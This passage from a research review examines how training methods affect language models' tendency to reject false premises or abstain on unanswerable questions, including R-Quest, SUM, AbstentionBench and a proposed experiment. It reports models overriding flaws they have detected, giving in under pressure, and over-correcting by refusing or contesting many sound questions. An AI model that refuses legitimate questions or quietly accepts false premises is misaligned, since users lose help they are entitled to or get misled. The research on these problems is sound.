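By those figures, an invalid question was about 1.7 times as likely as a valid one to pass the filter. The filter also discards questions on which nearly all attempts agree, and most of these are presumably valid, which would explain the result.

The true share of flawed questions may be somewhat lower, because when Li and colleagues had the same model label questions for training, they told it to class a question as invalid if it was meaningful but open-ended, or if the model could not judge it reliably. Of 1,317 R-Zero questions labelled invalid, 29% contradicted themselves, 27% had no solution, 24% were ambiguous and 14% lacked information. More than half therefore presupposed something impossible, which makes them more like questions with false premises than questions with missing ones.

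Li and colleagues tested whether invalid questions harm training. They took 1,273 questions, 507 of them invalid, and had GPT-5.6 Sol repair the invalid ones while keeping their subject and difficulty roughly the same. They then trained the Qwen3 base model separately on the original and repaired sets. The two runs progressed similarly at first and then diverged. The model trained on the repaired set finished with an average of 49.91 across seven maths benchmarks, compared with 46.54 for the one trained on the original set. The untrained model scored 46.17, so training on the original set had raised the average by only 0.37 points by the end.

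This is good evidence that invalid questions in reinforcement learning can lower maths accuracy on sound problems, but nobody tested whether the two solvers differed in how readily they accepted a flawed premise. Repairing a question also gives it a right answer, so the solver may have benefited from better labels. Li and colleagues suggest that removing invalid questions could stop training from reinforcing solutions based on unstated assumptions. That is close to the claim that training on flawed questions teaches models to accept false premises, but they offer it as a possible explanation for other gains and did not test it.

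Invalid questions can't explain all of R-Zero's decline. Its maths score peaked at 49.1 in round three and fell to 34.6 by round ten, well below the untrained model's. By then the most common answer was right for only 2% of the valid questions. The questions had also become repetitive, with three types of problem making up 60% of a sample from the fifth round's training data.

### A solver that rejects questions

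Li and colleagues' system, R-Quest, starts by teaching the solver to reject invalid questions. The solver trains on 1,943 questions from R-Zero, 59% of them invalid, and is told to answer "INVALID" if a question is flawed. Its reward is 1 for a right answer or a justified rejection and -0.5 for rejecting a sound question. In the main loop, the solver judges each new question nine times. If most judgements are "INVALID", the questioner gets a negative reward and the question stays out of the training set. A separate check discourages repetition.

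| After ten rounds | R-Zero | R-Quest |
|---|---|---|
| New questions that are valid | 49% | at least 94% |
| Most common answer correct, valid questions only | 2% | 55% |
| Average maths score | 34.6 | 51.9 |
| Invalid questions that the solver rejects | 10–26% (all rounds) | 86% |

The last row comes from a test on 297 held-out questions, with the same instructions about "INVALID". It shows that ten rounds of training on mostly flawed questions did not teach R-Zero's solver to spot them. It doesn't show that R-Zero taught the solver to accept invalid questions, since that would require comparing the rate with the untrained model's. R-Zero also never trained its solver to use the word "INVALID".

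R-Quest's solver rejected 86% of invalid questions, but it over-corrected and rejected many valid ones too. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of invalid questions it rejects and the share of valid ones it accepts, was 72.9%. It must therefore have accepted only about 60% of the valid questions. In signal detection terms, it had a sensitivity of about 1.3 and a bias of −0.4.

The initial training may have encouraged this. On its mix of questions, a solver that rejected everything would average 0.59 − 0.5 × 0.41, or about 0.38 per question. One that attempted everything and solved 60% of the valid questions would average 0.25. The penalty for rejecting valid questions was too small to discourage indiscriminate rejection.

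### Training on problems that all have answers

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 ordinary competition maths problems with known answers. The models received a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Shi and colleagues then tested them on unanswerable questions and counted only the exact reply "I don't know" as a refusal.

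All four models refused less often after training. On a set of unanswerable maths word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 30% to 8%, and the other three models refused 1% or fewer after training.

A result from *Honesty Is a Race*, by Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), helps explain why. They analyse GRPO, the algorithm behind R-Zero, which scores each attempt at a problem against the average of a group of attempts. Suppose that a model makes n attempts and refuses with probability h. Let R be the average reward for refusing and A the average reward for answering. Training then pushes the model towards refusing by an expected amount

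(n − 1) h (1 − h)(R − A)

where a negative value is a push towards answering. On a solvable problem, R is 0 and A is the model's chance of answering correctly. The push is therefore negative unless the model never gets the problem right. With eight attempts, a refusal rate of 30% and 70% accuracy when it answers, the push is about −1.03. Once refusals fall to 1%, it shrinks to −0.05, because few groups still contain one. For the same reason, a model that has nearly stopped refusing rarely produces a refusal that later training could reward. Shi and colleagues used a different algorithm, PPO, but answering has the same advantage there.

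The formula also applies to the incomplete rectangle problem in R-Zero. Refusing earns 0 and answering earns 0.5 on average, so training on it discourages objections much as training on a sound question does, even though objecting to this one would have been right.

### Adding questions without answers

Shi and colleagues also tried replacing some of the solvable problems with unanswerable ones and rewarding the models for refusing to answer them. To make these, they had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite competition problems to remove or blur a condition, introduce an unrealistic one, refer to something absent from the problem, or delete the question itself. In one problem, for example, "subsets of {1, 2, …, 2015}" became subsets of "some positive integers". Two of the researchers checked 300 samples from each of two candidate models and judged 87% of o3-mini's rewrites correct, compared with 67%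 of GPT-4o's. They called the dataset Synthetic Unanswerable Math, or SUM.

The table compares training on solvable problems alone with training on data that was 10% SUM. The last column shows the average score on five benchmarks of answerable maths problems.

| Model | Refuses unanswerable maths | Refuses unanswerable factual questions | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 53% → 50% |
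| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 53% → 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 34% → 32% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 49% → 47% |

The three larger models refused most unanswerable maths problems and lost only two to four points of accuracy, so they must have learned to distinguish unanswerable problems from answerable ones fairly well. Refusing more often across the board cannot explain this result on its own. If a model couldn't tell which tenth of the questions was unanswerable and answered half of the others correctly, it would get an average reward of 0.1 for refusing and 0.45 for answering, so training would still push it to answer. Such a model would get more reward for refusing only on problems that it would solve less than about one time in nine.

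The smallest model needed more SUM data, reaching a refusal rate of about 90% only when SUM made up 30% of its training data. Larger shares could reduce accuracy on answerable problems. At 50%, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on them fell from about 55% to 45%.

The factual results are harder to interpret because every answerable question in the evaluation was a maths problem. A model that refused all factual questions would have scored 100% on the factual set, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 99%. The factual questions come closer to false premises than the maths problems do, since they include "where are all aliens located?", which presupposes that there are aliens.

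Shi and colleagues also told the model in every question to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. Users rarely do this, so the results, like those of Ling and colleagues, may be weaker evidence about whether models object without being invited to. Even a justified "I don't know" also doesn't correct a false premise.

*Abstain-R1* (2026) describes a stricter reward. On an unanswerable question, a model with 3 billion parameters had to both abstain and correctly identify what was missing to be rewarded. It improved at both and still performed well on answerable questions. Another approach is to give a model some reward for "I don't know" on any question. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards of this kind can substantially reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, especially in larger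 models.

### Sound prompts can discourage objections

Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments with computer code come closer to premise acceptance. They gave a model short Python functions, half of which contained a bug, and asked whether each was correct. Answering "correct" always earned a reward b, even for a buggy function. Answering "buggy" earned a reward r only if the model also supplied an input on which the function failed.

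For buggy functions, their theory predicts that the model will object more often after a training step if

p × r/b > 1 + κ

Here p is the share of the model's objections that come with a valid input, weighted toward functions for which the model still gives both answers. The term κ (kappa) measures how much rewarding the answer "Correct" on correct functions also makes the model more likely to give that answer on buggy ones.

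This pull appeared in training. Even when objecting was rewarded slightly more than agreeing, the model at first almost stopped objecting to buggy functions, and it recovered only after its answers on the correct functions had settled. The correct functions had caused this early drop, since objections increased from the start in a run on buggy functions alone, where κ is zero.

If the reward for objections is too high, models can over-correct and object to many correct functions. When p × r/b, measured before training, was 3, the two models tested called only 45% and 52% of the correct functions correct. When it was 2, they judged correct functions about as well as before training.

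Unlike a loaded question, the prompt in this setting asks outright whether the function is correct. The setting still shows how rewarding unchecked agreement can suppress objections, and how good prompts contribute to that when they get the same reply as bad ones.

### What released models show

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) built *AbstentionBench*, on which Luo and colleagues tested their fine-tuned models. Its 20 datasets contain more than 35,000 unanswerable questions of six types: false premises, unknown answers, missing context, unclear intent, subjective answers and outdated information. A judge model counts any reply that avoids a direct answer as abstaining, including one that points out a mistaken assumption and answers a corrected version of the question.

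They tested two sizes of Tülu 3, whose developers released a copy of the model after each stage of training. The table gives the share of unanswerable questions on which each copy abstained, followed by its accuracy on answerable ones.

| Stage | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44%, 42% | 49%, 50% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 43%, 65% | 57%, 70% |
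| After preference training | 53%, 74% | 67%, 79% |
| After reinforcement learning | 51%, 75% | 66%, 79% |

The last stage used maths problems and instructions that a program can check. It lowered abstention by only one or two points, much less than Shi and colleagues found. Preference training had earlier raised abstention by ten points in both models. Some of the earlier gains may come from overlap, because Tülu's training data include examples from the CoCoNot dataset, which also supplies part of AbstentionBench.

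Fine-tuning and preference training improved abstention on most types of question. The main exception was questions with missing context, where supervised fine-tuning sharply reduced abstention in the smaller model. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the training data contained few such questions. If they are right, the drop fits the lack-of-objections hypothesis, and training on flawed prompts wasn't needed to cause it.

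A larger drop appeared in models trained to reason at length. DeepSeek's R1 Distill abstained on 46% of unanswerable questions, compared with 66% for Llama 3.3 70B, the model it was built from. Another reasoning model, s1.1, abstained on 43%, compared with 71% for the Qwen2.5 model it was built from. The average drop is 24 percentage points, which Kirichenko and colleagues report as 24%. Abstention fell even on maths and science questions.

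These two comparisons don't isolate reinforcement learning. R1 Distill learned from the outputs of the full R1 model, and s1.1 learned from worked examples of reasoning. The drop is perhaps better evidence that distillation, which trains a student model on a teacher's reasoning, can remove much of the student's tendency to abstain.

The benchmark has four sets of false-premise questions, including FalseQA and (QA)². Llama 3.1 8B Instruct did worst on this type, abstaining on 53% of the questions, compared with 69% to 95% for each other type. But reasoning models did not always do worse on false premises. OpenAI's o1, which learns to reason through reinforcement learning, abstained slightly less often than GPT-4o overall (66% against 69%) but did better on (QA)² and on CoCoNot's false presuppositions. Sathyanathan and colleagues likewise found that reasoning helped most models reject false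 claims. A model's performance on missing premises may therefore be a poor guide to how training has affected its handling of false ones.

### Newer models

The gap between reasoning models and ordinary ones persists in newer models. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) compared the reasoning and ordinary versions of six models, including Qwen3-32B and Olmo-3.1-32B. They used 500 questions from AbstentionBench and 500 from QuestBench, whose unanswerable questions are school maths problems with one value removed. The reasoning models did worse at abstaining than at answering, even though the prompt warned them that information might be missing. The ordinary versions were better at abstaining on average, and in four of the six pairs.

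Tsvilodub and colleagues attribute the difference to reasoning training, although paired versions of a model may also differ in other ways. They reversed some of it with more reinforcement learning, training four small reasoning models on a mixture with about 60% unanswerable questions and penalising needless reasoning. Abstention improved by 14.7% on average, and the models kept their ability to answer. The effect evidently depends on which replies the reward favours, not on reinforcement learning as such.

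Three studies of Olmo 3, whose developers also released copies from each stage of training, support this view. According to *Stick to What You Know* (2026), preference training made the 7-billion-parameter version refuse more often, and reinforcement learning then increased the share of its factual claims that were supported. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) measured how well Olmo 3 distinguished sound descriptions of research methods from incoherent ones. Its score fell from 0.44 after fine-tuning to 0.39 after preference training, then rose to 0.61 after two rounds of reinforcement learning. Its score for distinguishing genuine statistics from fabricated ones was only 0.06 at the end, up from 0.02, so the model had become better at catching contradictions but barely better at catching false facts. Blank and colleagues found that Olmo 3 learned to abandon right answers under pressure during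 preference training and still did so after reinforcement learning.

Researchers have so far trained questioners and solvers of this kind mainly on maths. *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge model so that the loop can also handle tasks whose answers no program can check. A question with a false premise, such as why queen bees forage less in late summer, could then enter training, and its effect would depend on whether the judge scored a fluent explanation or a correction higher.

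A model can therefore lose its tendency to object without training on flawed prompts. Shi and colleagues caused this by training on solvable competition problems, so a developer who removed every false premise from a training set could still get the same result.

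## Do trained models miss the flaw, and what restores the correction?

A chatbot that recommends an antibiotic for flu may have missed the false premise that antibiotics treat flu, or it may have detected it and answered anyway. In signal detection terms, the first failure is low sensitivity and the second is a high threshold for objecting. A model with low sensitivity needs better knowledge or a better way of checking, whereas a model with a high threshold only has to object more readily. Models often detect missing conditions and answer anyway, but small models, at least, seem to miss false factual premises much more often than missing conditions.

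### Reasoning that finds the flaw and ignores it

Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, tested Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, on 404 maths, history and science questions that lacked necessary information. A judge model was given each question and Qwen3-4B's reasoning, but not its final answer, and classified the reasoning as identifying a specific flaw in 316 questions (78%). Qwen3-4B still gave an unsupported answer to 135 of those (43%).

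In one problem, John has physical therapy for six weeks at $125 an hour, and the model has to find the total cost. Its reasoning included the fact that the number and length of the sessions were missing, but it still answered $750, on the grounds that a number was probably expected. This is much like accommodation, because the model supplied a weekly one-hour session to reach an answer.

Qwen3-4B failed on about 214 of the 404 questions, so these overrides make up roughly three in five failures. In the rest, it either missed the flaw or never finished its reply. But the judge's definition of an override is broad. The final reply about John counted as an unsupported answer even though it said that the problem didn't give the number of sessions and stated the assumption behind the $750. The 43% therefore overstates how often the model found a flaw but didn't mention it.

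An earlier paper, *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025), tested five reasoning models on 1,000 unanswerable maths problems from the SUM dataset. When the models failed, they either invented the missing detail or kept reasoning until they ran out of space. The researchers interrupted these failed attempts partway through and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the attempts that had run out of space, the model could abstain correctly when interrupted. When asked why a problem was unanswerable, the models also often explained the flaw correctly. But that question presupposes that the problem has no answer, so a correct explanation shows only that a model can find the flaw once told there is one.

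A second test avoids this difficulty. Liu and colleagues trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, on 2,000 pairs of answerable and unanswerable problems. On new problems, the probe's accuracy rose as the model reasoned, ending above 80% for most models. The models therefore contained information about the flaw even when their answers did not reflect it.

### False premises leave a weaker trace

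Those results concern flawed maths problems and missing information. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, used probes on real false premises as well, in five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. He measured each signal by its *AUROC*, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen flawed question as more suspect than a randomly chosen sound one. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If the signal follows the bell curves of signal detection theory, then

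sensitivity = √2 × z(AUROC)

| Signal | SelfAware | CREPE |
|---|---|---|
| Words in the question, with no model involved | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| The model's confidence in its answer | 0.54–0.67 | 0.50–0.58 |
| Asking the model whether it can answer correctly | 0.61–0.88 | 0.54–0.66 |
| Probes of internal activity | 0.97–0.99 | 0.69–0.78 |

Many of the unanswerable questions in the SelfAware benchmark are philosophical or speculative. The probes did extremely well on it, but a program that used only the words in each question did nearly as well, so vocabulary alone is often enough to identify the unanswerable questions. CREPE's questions all come from the same Reddit forum, so vocabulary helps much less. The best probes scored 0.74 to 0.78 on CREPE, a sensitivity of about 1, compared with about 3 on SelfAware.

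The second row shows that these models were almost equally confident when answering questions with false premises and questions with sound ones. A developer who deleted replies in which a teacher seemed unsure would therefore miss nearly all of the false premises.

A weak probe result doesn't prove that a model has no internal signal that a premise is false. The probe may be too simple, and annotators themselves disagree about what some CREPE questions presuppose. Larger models may also detect more false premises, and Sathyanathan and colleagues often found some doubt in the reasoning behind replies that supported false claims. But for small models, Wagner's results suggest that lowering the threshold alone won't be enough.

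### Warning the model only when it needs a warning

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to look for false assumptions. Wagner tried this on 120 CREPE questions with false premises and 120 without. He then gave the instruction only for the 35% of questions that a probe rated most suspect, and compared that with giving it for a random 35%. The last two columns below are calculated from his figures.

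| Model and policy | False premises contested (H) | Sound questions contested (F) | Sensitivity | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, always warned | 74% | 57% | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, warned at random | 26% | 20% | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, warned by probe | 42% | 14% | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, always warned | 76% | 78% | −0.1 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, warned by probe | 41% | 16% | 0.8 | 0.6 |

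Without a warning, neither model explicitly contested any premise, although Wagner's strict detector would have missed corrections in unusual wording. With a warning on every question, Qwen objected to sound questions slightly more often than to flawed ones. One of Llama's needless objections was that Neosporin, an antibiotic ointment, is not an antibiotic.

The probe made the objections more selective, but most would still be needless in ordinary use. Wang and colleagues found false premises in 13% of real chatbot questions. At that rate, Llama with the probe would contest about 55 false premises and 122 sound questions out of 1,000 questions. Some of the 55 corrections would also be wrong. Wagner's automatic check against CREPE's reference corrections confirmed only 53% of the always-warned Llama's explicit objections to false premises, though it also rejected some valid paraphrases.

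For missing conditions, the same approach works much better. Liu and colleagues used their probe to monitor a model's reasoning. When the probe signalled a flaw, they inserted an instruction that forbade unstated assumptions and told the model to reply "I don't know" if it needed any. Qwen3-8B then abstained on 75% of unanswerable SUM problems, up from 47%, and its accuracy on answerable ones stayed at about 61%. Letting the model stop early without this instruction raised correct abstention to only 59% and increased the share of invented answers from 17% to 30%.

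In a finished chatbot, a probe has to run alongside the model in every conversation, which may be inconvenient. Probes could be more practical in a complication pipeline. A developer who runs an open model as the teacher could use a probe to flag suspect prompts before the answers enter the training data.

### Training on a single payphone problem

Li and Gu's main contribution is a way to make the effect of an instruction permanent. They trained Qwen3-4B on one short problem, in which "that price" drops to $0.20 per minute after 16 minutes and the task is to find the cost of a 36-minute call. The initial price is missing, so the cost can only be given as $4 plus 16 times the initial price.

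The training works as follows:

1. Make a frozen copy of the model to serve as the teacher. Add two sentences to its prompt, telling it to answer if the given information is enough and to abstain if it isn't.
2. Give the student, which starts out identical, the same problem without the two sentences, and have it write 32 replies.
3. At every token of every reply, compare the student's probabilities for the next token with the teacher's.
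4. Adjust the student to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the student has had ten updates.

The teacher never writes a reply. It only rates the student's, much as NVIDIA's specialist models do. The difference that training reduces is

D = Σᵥ p(v) ln(p(v)/q(v))

averaged over the tokens of a reply. The sum runs over every possible next token v, and p and q are the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reasoning has just noted the missing price. The student gives a probability of 0.8 to making an assumption and 0.2 to stopping, while the teacher gives 0.1 and 0.9. Then D is about 1.36. Where the two agree, as they do throughout most of the arithmetic, D is close to 0. The training therefore acts mainly on the moments when the student is about to guess.

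Li and Gu tested the result on the 404 unanswerable questions and 340 answerable ones, without the two sentences except in the second row:

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Abstains on unanswerable questions | Right on answerable questions | Abstains needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 47.0% | 90.6% | 0% |
| Original, with the two sentences | 74.8% | 90.3% | 0.6% |
| Trained on 1,120 mixed problems | 76.7% | 90.0% | 0.9% |
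| Trained on 672 unanswerable problems | 83.4% | 89.1% | 1.2% |
| Trained on the payphone problem | 86.1% | 87.1% | 3.2% |
| Trained on the payphone problem with the first price restored | 45.8% | 90.3% | 0% |

The last row is the most important control. Restoring the sentence that gave the price made the problem solvable and removed the whole benefit, so the missing price was essential. Five short prompts without any mathematics, such as one about an unnamed option chosen under an unstated rule, also raised abstention, to 77% on average. Even a request to answer "a general question", with no question attached, raised it to 76%.

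The student abstained more often than its teacher, whose behaviour is in the second row. This looks like a lower threshold for abstaining rather than better recognition of flaws. By the standard signal-detection formulas, sensitivity is about 3 in both rows, while bias falls from 0.9 to 0.4. These estimates are rough, because 3.2% is only 11 questions. Li and Gu's probes support this reading. Classifiers trained on the original model separated answerable from unanswerable questions equally well in the trained one, with an average AUROC of about 0.96 in both. But the share of identified flaws that the model overrode fell from 42.7% to 4.5%.

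The method needs no answer key, but it isn't entirely label-free, because the researchers knew the payphone problem was unanswerable when they chose it. Model size also matters. Qwen3-8B improved about as much as Qwen3-4B, but Qwen3-1.7B rose only from 54% to 64%, below the 70% it reached with the two sentences alone.

Abstaining is also not always the most helpful reply. The judge for the maths questions was told to count "a number or formula with variables" as an unsupported answer. A reply that gave the cost as $4 plus 16 times the first price could therefore have failed, although it is more informative than a refusal.

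The training didn't make the model refuse any of the harmless requests, and its refusal rate for harmful ones rose from 94% to 98%. Li and Gu found that the parameter changes for abstaining and for refusing harmful requests were almost unrelated. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in two small models, the patterns of internal activity that control abstention were partly the same for unclear questions, gaps in knowledge and conflicts with human values. The findings are compatible because one study compared parameter changes and the other compared internal activity, but a different training method could still affect refusals.

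### Why deleting flawed prompts may not be enough

A developer could instead remove the flawed prompts before training. Screening catches many of them, but the ValiMath audit showed that it misses some and discards many sound questions. Removing examples also does not reliably remove a learned behavior, as both Luo and colleagues and Blank and colleagues found.

If a model already registers flaws and overrides them, this is roughly what one would expect. Deleting flawed prompts with compliant answers removes some practice in going along, but it supplies no practice in objecting. The experiments behind *Abstain-R1* show what happens to a model that gets none. The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 4,600 examples written by DeepSeek-V3, with roughly equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. They then used reinforcement learning on SUM, with about 30% unanswerable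 problems. They also repeated the training with parts left out:

| Training | Refuses unanswerable questions | Refuses and explains the flaw correctly | Right on answerable questions | Refuses answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 9.4% | 0.6% | 48.8% | 18.8% |
| Both stages | 68.1% | 55.1% | 57.2% | 20.4% |
| Fine-tuning only | 51.9% | 37.0% | 55.4% | 17.3% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 65.1% | 8.5% | 53.3% | 12.5% |
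| No unanswerable questions | 4.4% | 3.1% | 67.5% | 0.5% |

The model in the last row almost stopped refusing, yet it had the highest accuracy on answerable questions, so a developer who compared only accuracy would have picked it. This shows that a training set of entirely sound questions can produce a model that hardly ever objects. It isn't a direct test of filtering, because the omitted questions came with good replies, and a filter would ideally remove questions with bad replies. Rewriting the replies to flawed prompts, as Luo and colleagues did, avoids training only on sound questions because the flawed prompts stay in the data.

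### Rewarding a correct explanation

The fourth row of that table shows a weakness of rewarding abstention. Reinforcement learning alone taught the model to refuse, but the model's explanations were seldom right. The fine-tuning examples gave it explanations to imitate, and reinforcement learning then improved on them.

On an unanswerable question, the model earns 0.3 for saying "I don't know" and another 0.7 if a second model judges that the response identifies what is wrong with the question. On an answerable question, it earns 1 for the right answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for "I don't know". The following calculation leaves out an additional reward for correct formatting.

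Let u be the chance that a question is unanswerable, judging by what the model can tell. Let a be the chance that it answers correctly if the question is answerable, c the chance that it explains the flaw correctly if the question is unanswerable, and m the size of the penalty for needless refusals. Refusing has the higher expected reward when

u/(1 − u) > (a + m)/(0.3 + 0.7c)

With a = 0.7, c = 0.8 and m = 1, the model should refuse only if u is above about 66%. Without the penalty (m = 0), that threshold falls to 45%. The model also refused more without the penalty in the experiments, turning down 82% of unanswerable questions but also 36% of answerable ones. Changing the size of the penalty therefore adjusts the threshold, although a penalty of 0.5 gave slightly worse results on both kinds of question than a penalty of 1.

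Examples in the prompt can bring out this behaviour, as reinforcement learning does. Five worked examples, only one of them unanswerable, raised the original model's refusals of unanswerable questions from 9% to 59% and its needless refusals from 19% to 23%. The model probably had much of the ability already, since it changed so much after a single example of objecting.

The required wording, "I don't know", suits false premises badly. One test question asks which fruit we can get from an apple tree, a banana or an orange. The trained model refused and explained that neither option fits. That is a good correction, but the model did know the answer, which is neither. Several other models replied "Apple", and the researchers criticise them for repairing the question instead of pointing out its false premise. Bob also repaired the question when he replied "She is ten months old", and between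 people that is often a good reply.

### What extra caution costs

*DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) measures the drawbacks of training models to abstain. Its benchmark has 1,000 questions about the video game Minecraft. For 700 of them, the answer is in a March 2025 copy of the game's wiki, which a search program can look through for the model. The other 300 are about features that the wiki documented only later, so the correct response is that the information is unavailable.

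The researchers tested three models that other groups had fine-tuned to abstain, including Abstain-R1. All three abstained correctly more often than their base models but attempted fewer of the answerable questions. Trust-Align 3B was the most extreme, abstaining on 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 35.7% for its base model, but attempting only 43.6% of the answerable ones. The search found the relevant passage for 91% of the answerable questions, so failed searches can't explain this. Gemini 2.5 Flash, without reasoning, abstained on almost as many unanswerable questions (87.7%) and still attempted 78.7% of the answerable ones. Gemini is a much stronger model, so the comparison doesn't show that fine-tuning was the wrong choice for a small one, but it does show that much of Trust-Align's abstention was indiscriminate.

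Cancer-Myth found a similar problem with prompting. A carefully optimised cautionary prompt raised a model's correction rate for false premises to about 80%, but it also led the model to find false premises in 41% of 150 questions that doctors had confirmed were sound.

DECLINECRAFT also reveals a kind of over-correction that tests with fixed answers can miss. One question asks how many armor points copper horse armor provides. The wiki first documented this item in July 2025, after the cut-off. Qwen3 32B, with reasoning on, replied that it "is not a recognized item in the game" and would therefore provide 0 points. Thakur and colleagues call this *premise denial*, the rejection of a premise the model has no way to check. A benchmark that rewards every objection would encourage it.

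Reasoning made premise denial more common. When models had to answer without a search, switching reasoning on lowered correct abstention by 14 points on average across 13 models, and more than half of the lost abstentions became premise denials. Ling and colleagues recommend longer reasoning to reduce needless abstention, but here reasoning also reduced justified abstention. The earlier finding was that reasoning helps models reject false claims, but part of that improvement may come from a general readiness to reject unfamiliar claims.

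Giving models evidence from one search raised average correct abstention from 17% to 56% and the share of answerable questions they attempted from 91% to 97%. Lowering the threshold for abstaining could not have produced both gains. But when models could request up to two further rounds of searching, correct abstention fell to 46%. In one case, GPT-OSS 120B correctly abstained on a question about the Sulfur Cube after one search, but after further searches it answered using a passage about a different creature, the Magma Cube.

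### Which remedies have faced false premises?

These remedies look more interchangeable than they are, because researchers tested them on different flaws:

| Remedy | Flaws in the test questions |
|---|---|
| Screening maths questions (ValiMath) | Mostly contradictory, impossible or missing conditions |
| Rewriting replies as abstentions | Several types; the gain was clear on false premises but not on missing context |
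| Warning chosen by a probe (Wagner) | False premises in Reddit questions |
| Probe and instruction during reasoning (Liu and colleagues) | Missing, unclear or unrealistic conditions in maths problems |
| Training on one problem (Li and Gu) | Missing information |
| Reward for explaining the flaw (*Abstain-R1*) | Several types pooled, including false premises |
| Fine-tuning to abstain (Thakur and colleagues) | Missing knowledge about true premises |
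| Cautionary prompt (Cancer-Myth) | False premises about cancer |

The largest improvements with the fewest drawbacks come from tests on missing information, and the method used there may not work as well on false premises. It trains a model to imitate a prompted copy of itself, so the model can learn only distinctions that the copy already makes. When Li and Gu told Qwen3-4B that it could abstain, it abstained on 75% of unanswerable questions and on fewer than 1% of answerable ones, so it was worth imitating. When Wagner told Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B to look for false assumptions, they objected to 57% and 78% of sound questions. Training a model to imitate them would probably teach it to over-correct.

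Li and Gu suggest using a stronger teacher or looking up the facts when neither the model nor its prompted copy detects a subtle factual error. The bee question could be such a case, because some small models may not know which bees collect nectar, and changing their threshold for objecting would not give them that knowledge.

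## How could the claim be tested directly?

A small laboratory could test all four links of the claim with an open model of about 7 billion parameters, since Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a model of that size on four graphics cards. The design below is a proposal, and a pilot would have to check the numbers it assumes.

### Four training sets

The laboratory would complicate several thousand seed prompts with a pipeline such as Evol-Instruct and have one teacher answer both versions. From these it would build four training sets, each one arm of the experiment:

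1. *Seed:* the seed prompts with the teacher's replies.
2. *Evolved:* the complicated prompts with the teacher's replies.
3. *Repaired:* the complicated prompts with every false premise put right, and new replies from the teacher to the prompts that changed. The bee question would now ask why *workers* collect less nectar in late summer.
4. *Corrected:* the complicated prompts, false premises included, with a corrective reply to each false premise.

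The last three sets would use the same sound prompts and replies, word for word, so they would differ only where a premise is false. Li and colleagues did the same with 766 sound maths questions when they compared original and repaired sets. All four sets need equal numbers of examples and similar reply lengths, so the teacher would have to write longer answers to the seed prompts than it normally does. The teacher would also write the corrective replies, after the laboratory tells it which premise is false, to keep the Corrected set in the same style as the others. Every run should mask users' messages in the same way, because Slocum and colleagues found that masking affects how well a model absorbs a false fact.

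| Comparison | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Premises of complicated prompts against those of their seeds | The rewriting link |
| Teacher's replies to false premises, before and after filtering | The answering link |
| Evolved students against Repaired students | The learning link |
| The same two groups on real users' questions | The transfer link |
| Corrected students against Repaired students | Whether the harm comes from a lack of objections |
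| Evolved students against Seed students | The overall effect of complicating prompts |

The Seed students are also needed to test whether complicated prompts teach agreement even when the prompts are sound. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes a small Gemma model trained on maths problems in which the user always proposed a correct solution and the reply always confirmed it. The model learned to confirm wrong solutions as well. If sound complicated prompts have a similar effect, the Repaired students will also accept more false premises, and only a comparison with the Seed students and the original model would reveal the increase.

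The Corrected set carries a different risk: the model could learn to challenge sound prompts too. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on cancer questions with false premises, paired with corrections. After training, the model clearly corrected 89% of such premises, up from 1%, but it also challenged all 100 test questions whose premises were true. The training questions with true premises came from a general science dataset, so the model may have learned to object to any question about cancer. The Corrected set therefore needs sound prompts on the same subjects as the flawed ones.

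### Labelling the premises

A model would first list the assumptions in each prompt. One method that Wang and colleagues tested turns the question into a statement, then extracts its explicit and implicit assumptions. The laboratory would keep the premises that rewriting added and drop any pair whose seed prompt was already flawed.

Next, a model would check each added premise against sources, but its verdict can't be final. None of the models that Wang and colleagues tested, including one specialised in medicine, accepted even half of the true premises about cancer, with or without evidence. On simpler facts, Gemini 3 Flash with web search rejected roughly 95% of false premises and 24% of true ones. If rewriting added one premise to each of 20,000 prompts and 3% of those premises were false, a checker with these rejection rates would flag 570 false premises and 4,656 true ones, so nearly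 nine in ten flags would be wrong.

People would therefore have to judge the flagged premises, plus a random sample of the unflagged ones to estimate how many false premises the checker missed. Two annotators would work independently, with access to sources but without knowing which prompts are rewrites, and a third would settle disagreements. At two minutes per judgement, the first two would need about 350 hours for the flagged premises alone, and their time may well cost more than the training.

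The laboratory should report agreement in a way that allows for chance. If each annotator calls 10% of the premises false, they will agree on 82% by luck (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). Agreement on 90% then gives a Cohen's kappa, the usual corrected measure, of only

(0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

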